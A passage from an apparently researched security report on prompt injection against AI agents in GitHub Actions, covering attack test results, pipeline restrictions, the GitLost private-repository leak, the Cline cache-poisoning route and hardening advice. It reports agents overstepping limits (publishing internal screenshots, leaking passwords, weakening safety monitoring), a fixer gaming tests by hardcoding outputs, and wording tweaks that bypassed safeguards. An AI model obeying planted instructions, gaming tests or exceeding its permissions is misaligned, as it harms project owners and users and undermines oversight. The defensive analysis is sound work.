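| Only trusted authors | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this set |
| Comment-only permissions | 4 | 9 | Everything |
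| First three restrictions together | 4 | 2 | A review misled through the description, the bill |
| First three plus trusted authors | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this set |

The figures compare the restrictions but don't measure the risk to a particular project. All nine attacks succeeded at the start because the researchers chose attacks and models that would give that result. A project owner using a more resistant model would start with fewer successful attacks.

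Setting `persist-credentials: false` on the checkout step, which copies the repository, stops it from saving the job token on the runner. The step normally leaves the token there in a lightly encoded form so that later Git commands can log in, and any agent that can read that file can steal the token. In the tests, no useful tasks failed because of this setting. It can't protect the Gemini API key, because the checkout step never handles that key. A later step that pushes code will need its own login, but the fixer described earlier already leaves pushing to a separate job.

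**Restricted tools.** Every attempted credential theft in this set needed a shell command, so all of them failed once the agent had no suitable one. Misleading a reviewer requires no command. Whether credential theft fails also depends on which tools remain, as Microsoft (2026) showed with Claude Code's file-reading tool.

The workflow **deletes every Markdown file** (`.md`) before the agent starts. This removes the hostile instruction file but doesn't stop attacks through descriptions. It also deletes the owner's guidance and any documentation that needs review. Other file formats are left in place. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript, though the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could use either. Restoring the base branch's versions seems better because the agent keeps the owner's instructions.

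**The trusted-author filter** checks GitHub's label for the author's relationship to the project and skips pull requests from anyone outside a chosen group. All nine attacks came from outside the group, so the workflow skipped them all. The loss of one task in five understates the effect on a public project, because contributors outside the group get no automatic review. The filter also doesn't protect against a hostile instruction file that someone has already merged.

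With comment-only permissions, the agent still reviews every pull request, but it can only post advice and can't merge anything. None of the nine attacks aimed to merge anything. In the thefts, the agent published the credential in a comment, which the restriction allows. The misled reviews succeeded as soon as the agent failed to mention the flaw, and the owner had to pay for the oversized request whatever the agent was allowed to do afterwards. The restriction doesn't make the review trustworthy, but it is still worth having because it keeps a misled agent from merging the flaw itself and limits what a thief can do with a stolen job token.

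Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the first three restrictions for projects that want automatic reviews of outsiders' changes. Restricting tools and removing Markdown each prevented one useful task, presumably the same one, since combining them also prevented only one. Adding the author filter blocked the last two attacks but prevented another task. In these tests, the filter alone blocked just as many attacks and kept four useful tasks instead of three. The other restrictions would still matter if an attacker took over a trusted account or got a hostile file merged, but the nine attacks didn't include either case.

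The comparison excludes maintainer approval before each run. Isbarov and colleagues treat this as a different service because it prevents harm only by blocking unapproved runs, leaving approved runs as exposed as before.

### What an oversized pull request costs

GitHub allows up to 65,536 characters in a pull request's description. An attacker can fill that space and ask for a very long answer at no cost to themselves, while the project's owner pays for every token. This is the denial-of-wallet attack in the last row of the first table, and it worked on all four products. A model trained to refuse suspicious instructions may not refuse this one, because the request is for more of the agent's normal work.

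With Claude Opus 4.7, the description came to about 22,100 tokens. At $5 per million input tokens, reading it once costs about $0.11. An answer of 32,000 tokens, the maximum in the test, costs another $0.80 at $25 per million. The total would be $0.91, but the measured cost was $1.11 because the software resent the description on each turn.

When the agent refused, the run still cost $0.32, all of it for input. Better judgement by the model can therefore cut the cost by about 70%, but not to zero. For 100 such pull requests, the researchers project a model bill of $32 to $111 and 400 minutes of runner time. They didn't run the full campaign, and GitHub might slow an account that opened so many pull requests.

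These sums are small for a company but not for a volunteer project with a monthly budget of $50. A run can exceed its dollar cap because Claude Code checks the cap only after a response has finished, and a single long response can cost $0.80. A short script could avoid the model charge by skipping the agent when a description exceeds, say, 10,000 characters. It would also reject a few honest pull requests with long descriptions, which a maintainer could send for review by hand. A limit on runs per hour would limit spending from attackers who send many shorter requests.

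Isbarov and colleagues suggest a related attack that they chose not to test. An outsider could repeatedly submit material that breaks the model provider's content rules, hoping the provider will suspend the owner's key. Reviews would then stop, and maintainers might mistake the failed runs for an ordinary outage. A separate key for each repository would at least keep the suspension from affecting other projects.

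### Why simulated attacks gave the wrong answer

Testing an agent in simulation takes fewer resources than live runs. The model receives a task and some hostile text, and a program returns made-up results for its tool calls. Isbarov and colleagues adapted three well-known simulators to pipeline attacks and compared them with live runs on GitHub. They had both simulated and live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. In the live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 of these combinations and failed in 55.

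| Simulator | Real successes it predicted, of 14 | Real failures it marked as successes, of 55 | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the higher agreement only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and 80% did. An owner relying on either would have concluded that all 14 successful attacks were harmless.

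Most of the misses happened because the simulator had no checkout step to save a credential, so when an agent obeyed the hostile text and looked for one, the simulated shell returned nothing. Because AgentDojo didn't reproduce the sandbox or the network rules, it also counted some attacks as successful that GitHub's runner would have stopped.

The comparison is harder on the simulators than a random set of attacks would be, because six of the ten underlying test tasks depended on something that exists only on a real runner. The simulators' designers also never meant them for pipelines. Adding a realistic file system would fix part of the problem. Simulation can still help an owner compare prompts quickly. GitInject itself can rebuild a workflow's prompt and test it directly on a model in under five seconds, whereas a live run takes one or two minutes to set up. But a result from such a test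 needs confirmation on GitHub.

A scan of workflow files, like the one by Wang and colleagues, is a good way to choose which workflows to test live, but it can't show whether the model would obey the hostile text.

#### A test on a fixer

One discarded attack targeted the fixer, an Anthropic example that reads the log of a failed test and repairs the code. A model proposed a pull request that would add a test whose error message contained instructions, which the fixer would then read in the log. The instructions were to move a release label to unreviewed code, so that users who relied on the label would download it.

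The attack worked in all five runs when the researchers opened the pull request from the repository owner's account. The fixer never started when the pull request came from an outsider's fork, because its workflow reads a list of related pull requests from the triggering event, and GitHub leaves that list empty for forks.

A simulator would have reported a serious hole open to anyone on the internet. The live test showed that only people who can push to the repository can exploit it, though an attacker could still do so with one of their stolen accounts. The result also depends on which account the owner uses to send the hostile pull request. A test from the owner's account can exaggerate the danger from strangers, while a test only from a fork would miss the danger from a contributor's stolen login.

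### Testing one's own workflow

GitInject is open source, and adding a workflow to it takes two files, the workflow itself and a short description. An owner with one or two agents can also run the tests by hand.

The test needs a new repository with the same workflow file and the same version of every action. It should belong to the same organization as the real repository, so that the organization's rules on triggers and tokens apply, but it must not have access to the organization's real secrets. The agent still needs a working model key, which should be new, have a low spending limit and be deleted after the test.

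The owner can replace the other secrets with markers, random strings that give access to nothing. If a marker appears in a comment, a commit, a log or a record of network traffic, its location shows which restriction failed.

| Where the marker is | What a leak shows |
|---|---|
| The environment of the agent's step | The agent can read and publish its own credentials |
| A file outside the working folder | The file restrictions don't cover every tool |
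| The environment of another program on the runner | The agent can inspect other programs |
| A confidential paragraph in the repository | The search for secrets doesn't recognize ordinary text |

The owner should search for common encodings of the string as well as the exact string, and read a few of the comments in full, because agents in earlier attacks altered or encoded what they stole.

Configuration-file injection is easy to test safely. A pull request can add an instruction file that asks the reviewing agent to include an unusual but harmless word in its review. If the word appears, the agent has accepted instructions from an unmerged change. The owner can then try the same file in a subfolder and the same request in the pull request description. A model that follows a harmless request might still refuse a harmful one, so the test shows only that an attacker can get instructions to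 the agent this way.

Testing whether planted instructions mislead the reviewing agent requires a second version of each hostile pull request, with the same flaw but no planted instructions. If the agent misses the flaw in both versions, the result is not evidence that the attack worked, because the agent misses the flaw even without the instructions.

Ordinary tasks belong in the same test, because an agent that can't do anything will pass every hostile test. For the reviewer, five old pull requests with known problems are a reasonable start, ideally including one that changes documentation and one that really needs an instruction file. For the fixer, old failures with known repairs serve the same purpose.

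When an attack fails, the log should show why. A refusal by the model, a blocked command and a missing API key all produce the same harmless result, but a failure caused by a missing key is not evidence of security. One restriction can also hide faults in another. If the caller check stops every hostile pull request, the test never reaches the tool allowlist. The owner should first test all the restrictions together, then relax the caller check in the test repository only and see whether the remaining restrictions stop the attacks.

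#### How many runs

A language model can respond differently to the same text, so a single failed attack proves little. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that if an attack fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 43.4%. The figure comes from the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a range from a small sample. For no successes in *n* runs, the upper end of the 95% range is

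3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

With five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or about 43.4%. An attack that works 43.4% of the time would fail five times in a row about 6% of the time (0.566⁵).

| Runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of missing an attack that works 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% | 77% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 16.1% | 36% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 8% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 0.6% |

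The last column matters because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 pull requests give a 64% chance of at least one success. VentureBeat describes tests of Claude Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards, in which attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

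Those figures also show that attempts aren't fully independent. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, practically every attack would have succeeded well before the 200th attempt, but in some situations every attempt evidently failed. An owner therefore learns more from running ten differently worded attacks five times each than from running one attack 50 times.

Testing nine hostile cases and five ordinary ones five times each takes 70 runs. At an assumed average of $0.50 and four minutes per run, the tests would cost $35 and take a little under five hours of runner time. The owner can save longer series of 50 runs for the most damaging attacks, such as stealing a credential that can publish releases. If a fixed rule blocks an attack whatever the model does, a few runs are enough to confirm that the rule is active.

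#### When to repeat the tests

A test result applies to one combination of model, software and settings, and several of these can change without anyone editing the workflow. In June 2026, GitHub announced that from 16 July older versions of its checkout action would also refuse to fetch fork code in certain privileged workflows. Two nearly identical workflows can therefore respond differently to the same attack, because one that names only the major version, such as `v4`, gets the change automatically, while one fixed to an exact version keeps the old behaviour until its owner updates it.

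GitHub plans to start enforcing its default block on `pull_request_target`, the trigger GitInject used for its Gemini tests, on 2 December 2026. Until then, workflows still run and GitHub only records which runs the block would have stopped. Once GitHub enforces the block in a repository, the attacks from those tests will fail because the workflow won't start. If the owner later allows the trigger so that outsiders' changes can be reviewed, the attacks might work again, even though the agent and its permissions haven't changed.

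A small set of hostile and ordinary cases should run whenever the model, the action or the workflow file changes, and the full set after any change to triggers, tools or credentials. A monthly run would catch changes that the owner didn't make. Providers keep adding new kinds of configuration file, so someone should also check the release notes for files that the agent now loads automatically and add a test for each.

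## Harm that remains possible within the limits

A workflow can pass all of these tests and still do harm, because the owner has allowed some actions that can be harmful. An agent allowed to read a private file and post comments can post the file in a comment, and a fixer allowed to change source code can make bad changes. Narrower settings prevent some of this harm, but the rest requires measures outside the agent's job, such as a release process that shares nothing with that job or tests the agent has never seen.

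### Private data in a public comment

On 6 July 2026 the security firm Noma published an attack that made an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows copy a private file into a public comment. Levi explains in *GitLost* that the workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

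The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written as a request from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the request included a question about the contents of a private repository's README file. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent, so the attacker needed no permission to start it. The agent fetched the README files from the public and the private repository and posted both publicly.

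GitHub had safeguards against such requests. The researchers tried different wordings until the model complied with one that included the word "Additionally". GitHub could train a model to resist that wording, but an attacker can keep trying others.

This demonstration used Noma's own repositories and exposed a README, but the same request could have asked for more sensitive files, such as a design document or unreleased code. The agent needed no write access to the private repository, and posting one comment was within the workflow's limits. A search for secrets would probably have missed the leak.

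An owner had to give the agent its wide read access. According to GitHub's documentation, the agent's tools can normally read only the current repository and public ones, and an owner has to add another token to let them read other private repositories. Once the owner does, however, the `allowed-repos` setting defaults to everything that token can reach. An owner who wants the agent to consult one private library could therefore expose twenty private repositories by reusing a broad token.

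Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) fairly calls the workflow misconfigured, though the mistake is easy to make. Setting `allowed-repos: current` would have prevented this leak regardless of the model's output, but the agent then couldn't answer questions that depend on another repository. An agent that needs private material should work from a private repository and post its answers there.

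Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Noma also proposed a documentation note about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web reported that GitHub had not added the note when the attack became public, and had not answered questions from The Register. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* (Kiteworks, 2026) reports that GitHub later updated its documentation, but that Noma considers the underlying design flaw still present.

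#### Filtering what the agent reads

One defence is to keep strangers' text from reaching the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks each item by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch |
| `approved` | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
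| `unapproved` | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| `none` | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| `blocked` | Content from users the owner has blocked |

The owner sets the lowest trust level of content the agent may see. According to GitHub's documentation, public repositories are automatically set to `approved`, which would hide a stranger's issue from the agent. For agents that need to sort strangers' issues, GitHub Next suggests `unapproved`, which still lets in content from an attacker who has contributed a harmless correction.

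Maintainers can also let a single item through by adding a label or, if the owner enables it, an emoji reaction. This review works well against text that looks hostile, but a maintainer might have approved Noma's issue because it looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The filter also lets through anything posted from a maintainer's stolen account.

#### Controlling where private data can go

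A stricter defence assumes that the agent will sometimes obey the wrong person. GitHub Next describes a security model that gives each agent and each destination a set of secrecy tags. An agent needs a private repository's tag before it can read from that repository. It may write to a destination only if

agent's secrecy tags ⊆ destination's secrecy tags

Suppose the agent may read a private repository P. The agent's set is then {P}, while a public comment has the empty set. Since {P} is not a subset of the empty set, the software blocks the comment. A comment inside P would be allowed. This rule would have stopped Noma's attack even if no one had recognized it as an attack.

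It also blocks harmless comments, because the tags record what the agent may read rather than what it put in the comment. An agent with access to P couldn't publicly thank someone for a bug report.

When GitHub Next described this model, GitHub Agentic Workflows tracked secrecy but did not enforce it, though that seems to have changed. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged six days after Noma's report, adds a way to turn off protections against private data flowing to public places, so the protections must already have been in the design. Strict mode rejects a general exemption but accepts exemptions for named tool servers. It is unclear whether GitLost prompted the change. An owner can test the protections by putting a random marker in a private test repository and asking for it in a public issue.

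### A cache shared with the release job

In February 2026 someone published an unauthorized version of Cline, a coding agent that developers install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the exposure to a workflow that sorted new issues. The workflow used Anthropic's action with the asterisk setting and shell access, so anyone who opened an issue could try to make the workflow's agent run commands.

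The workflow could read the GitHub repository and write to issues, but it couldn't push code. But GitHub let it share a cache with the nightly release workflow because both ran on the default branch. A cache stores downloaded packages and other files so that later jobs don't have to fetch or build them again.

Cline explains how an attacker could have used this:

1. A planted instruction in an issue's title makes the agent run the attacker's code.
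2. The code fills the cache until GitHub deletes the legitimate entries.
3. It stores altered files under the names that the release workflow expects.
4. That night, the release workflow loads the altered files and runs them with access to the publishing credentials.

The agent's job never needs the credentials itself. An auditor who read only the job's permissions would have concluded that the worst it could do was vandalize issues.

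Cline describes this route only as a possible way the thief got the token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the method. The rest of the timeline is better established.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | The researcher Adnan Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 9 February | Adnan Khan publishes it; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
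| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, by 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a corrected version and revokes the token |

The altered package installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. Apart from that and the version number, the package matched the previous release. The harm was small only because the attacker chose a harmless addition. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed the package during those eight hours.

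Some limits did not hold here because the owner had turned off the caller check and allowed a shell. The read-only code permission did hold, and Cline found no unauthorized commits, but that permission did not apply to the cache.

Cline has since stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. This closes the cache route completely but slows releases. Owners who do the same should still look for other things that an agent's job and a release job share, such as a long-lived company runner or a file that one job saves and the other loads.

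Cline also replaced its stored npm token with short-lived credentials that GitHub Actions requests for each release. With this setup, a credential stolen on 9 February would have expired by 17 February. But an attacker whose code runs inside the release job could still publish a package during that job, and the package would carry a valid record naming Cline's workflow as its source.

Two failures did not involve agents. The private report went unanswered for 39 days. Then, while replacing credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and checked the deletion on a management page that showed no active tokens. Cline now tests that the old credential no longer works, which takes a minute and would have prevented the February release.

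### Bad changes that a person approves

When writes are staged, a person decides whether to accept each repair, so a bad repair can still reach users if that person approves it. How often this happens depends on how many repairs are wrong and how carefully people read them.

The available figures don't describe either very well. Jha and colleagues cite a finding that developers who used AI assistants wrote less secure code but felt more confident about its security. They also cite an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI, more than 90% of which had at least one vulnerability. But a whole application has many more places for a flaw than a ten-line repair, and the audit doesn't show how human-written applications would have fared. The finding about confidence matters more here, because a confident developer has less reason to read the code closely.

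For repairs, the nearest figure comes from Gao and Peng's benchmark runs, in which 25% to 38% of patches were wrong, depending on the model. Newer models do better. Still, suppose 30 of a fixer's 100 repairs are wrong, and the maintainers accept every good repair and reject 80% of the bad ones. They merge 70 good repairs and six bad ones, so about 8% of merged repairs are wrong. If they become less careful and reject only half of the bad ones, they merge 15 of them and the share rises to 18%, even though the agent and its limits haven't changed.

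Copilot wrote GitHub's code change from 12 July, and a separate Copilot review raised six problems with it. In one, the general exemption turned off only one of the two protections it was supposed to turn off. In another, names supplied by the user went into a script without a check that they were safe. Copilot fixed both, and GitHub merged the change the same day. This example shows that an agent reviewer can catch real defects in security code before a merge, but not how often it does.

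The same discussion shows how hard it can be to interpret the output of many agents. It includes an automated review that reads "all systems nominal" alongside several automated reports of failed tests. The review was a test of the posting feature, but a hurried maintainer could mistake it for a verdict on the code. According to another comment, the threat detector failed to produce a result, but because it was in warning mode, the workflow still opened a pull request and asked for manual review.

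An owner can test how carefully a project reviews agents' work. With the maintainers' agreement, a colleague could open ten flawed pull requests in the fixer's usual format over a few months, closing any that are approved before they can be merged. If the maintainers catch seven, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, so the test can reveal a serious problem but not a small decline. It also takes up maintainers' time.

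For sensitive code, a second human reader helps most if both people read the change independently. A maintainer should also form an opinion of the change before reading the review agent's comments. Hostile pull requests misled reviewers in most of GitInject's live tests, and a reassuring comment is most likely to do harm when the maintainer reads it first. These measures don't help if neither reader knows enough to spot the flaw.

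#### Approvals that cover too little

A person may read carefully and still approve only part of what will run. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) studies systems that record an approval against one file, such as a deployment workflow. The deployment also reads other files, which may set cloud permissions or the number of people who must approve a risky change. If the system checks only that the approved file hasn't changed, it won't detect edits to the others.

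Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file that the run would read, and 296 of those, or 54.6%, left the approved file untouched. All were ordinary development commits. In a demonstration, a one-line edit to a settings file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero, and a check of the approved file still passed. Hossen chose repositories in which the approved file depended on other files, so the percentage doesn't apply to every project.

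When the fixer repairs a script in a permitted folder, it could change a deployment that someone has already approved. The simplest remedy is to deploy exactly the commit that the person approved. This prevents the problem for files in the repository, but any later edit then requires a new approval.

Some approvals have to last longer, such as permission to run one command every week. For these, Hossen proposes checking every file that the run is configured to read. In the 20 repositories, about one commit in ten would have required a new approval. The list of files shouldn't come from an agent alone. Codex and Claude Code included every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs, but in two of the other three they approved a cloud deployment without including any of the files that defined it.

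### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

A fixer's instructions are usually to make failing tests pass, which isn't quite what the owner wants. Suppose a shop's software charges too little for heavy parcels, and a test checks that the charge for 30 kg is $12. An agent can correct the formula, or it can add a line that returns $12 whenever the weight is exactly 30 kg. The second change passes the test and touches only one permitted file, but a customer sending 31 kg still pays the wrong price.

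Keeping the fixer out of the test folder prevents it from deleting the test but not from adding the line. Tests that the fixer can't see would catch that line. The owner can store them outside the repository and run them in a separate job after the fixer exits. That job should report only whether the repair passed, because a detailed error message would let the fixer target the hidden case too on its next attempt.

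Hidden tests are most useful against shortcuts that fit one example. They won't help if their author misunderstood the shipping rules in the same way as the author of the visible tests. They also need updating whenever the intended behaviour changes. For calculations like this one, a script can instead try hundreds of random weights and check that a heavier parcel never costs less to ship than a lighter one.

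A rejected shortcut may reappear in a later run. A pipeline agent usually starts each run without memory of earlier ones, but it can copy a rejected patch that it finds in a comment, on an old branch or in a saved skill.

An owner could start each new attempt from a clean branch and leave the rejected patch out of the prompt. The agent might then repeat an honest mistake that the old patch would have helped it avoid. A short note from a maintainer explaining what went wrong would keep most of the old patch's benefit without showing the agent the shortcut.

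### Doing more than the owner meant

Agents also cause harm when they take a request as permission for whatever seems necessary to complete it. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) describes a common case that the research group Glow Labs named PixelLeak. Developers asked agents to show that an interface change worked. The agents worked from the command line, but GitHub lets people attach images to a pull request only through the browser, so some agents published the screenshots in public repositories instead.

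Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations, some showing customers' billing records or unreleased features. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under employees' own usernames. At one manufacturer, the agent had run on an employee's laptop and posted to the employee's personal account, so the company's security team didn't notice.

The practice also spread through saved instructions. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents stored the method as a skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

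An agent with an employee's personal access token may be able to create a public repository in that employee's account and upload files to it. A network rule that allows `github.com` wouldn't stop the upload, because it goes to a permitted site. A pipeline with only a job token is better protected, because that token can't create such a repository.

Glow Labs recommends configuring agents not to work unattended, but pipelines are meant to run unattended. Giving the agent an approved place for screenshots, such as files attached to the workflow run, would be more practical. In a private repository, only people with access to the repository can open those files. This removes the usual reason for a workaround, though the agent could still invent another workaround.

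A missing file can have a similar effect. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant on a routine code review couldn't find its configuration file, read all the environment variables and leaked live passwords. A fixed script can check for the necessary files before the agent starts and fail the job if any are missing. The script will check only for files that someone thought to list, so the agent still shouldn't have access to the passwords.

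In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An owner should therefore store logs, alerts and detection rules where the agent's credentials can't change them. Someone still has to read those records, and an alert about a public upload may arrive after a stranger has copied the file.

### Whether smaller damage is enough

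A defender of limits could reply that their purpose is to keep the damage small when an agent goes wrong, not to make the agent trustworthy. By that standard, several of these cases count in favour of limits. Cline's issue-sorting job couldn't push code, so the company didn't have to repair its source repository. Noma's attack would have leaked nothing private if the agent had been able to read only the public repository. Kiteworks likewise points out that the agent in GitLost did only what its permissions allowed.

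This reply is convincing for leaks and thefts, because an agent with less access can lose less. But it depends on the owner knowing what the agent can reach. Cline's workflow file didn't mention the shared cache, and a broad token can expose repositories that its owner has forgotten. A product designed for isolation doesn't remove this difficulty. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that GitHub's protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that an owner adds.

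The reply is much weaker for changes that people accept. One faulty line in a password check can expose every account on a site, and the agent needs no more access to write that line than to correct a spelling mistake in the same file. A smaller patch is easier to read but isn't necessarily less harmful. For these changes, the damage depends on which code the agent may edit and how soon someone notices the mistake.

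An owner can decide which tasks to delegate by considering how easily a mistake could be undone and whether anyone has time to review the work. A wrong label on an issue takes seconds to undo, so occasional mistakes hardly matter. If nobody on the project has time to read repairs to the login code properly, the owner should leave the folder containing that code out of the fixer's `allowed-files` list and have the fixer report the failure instead.
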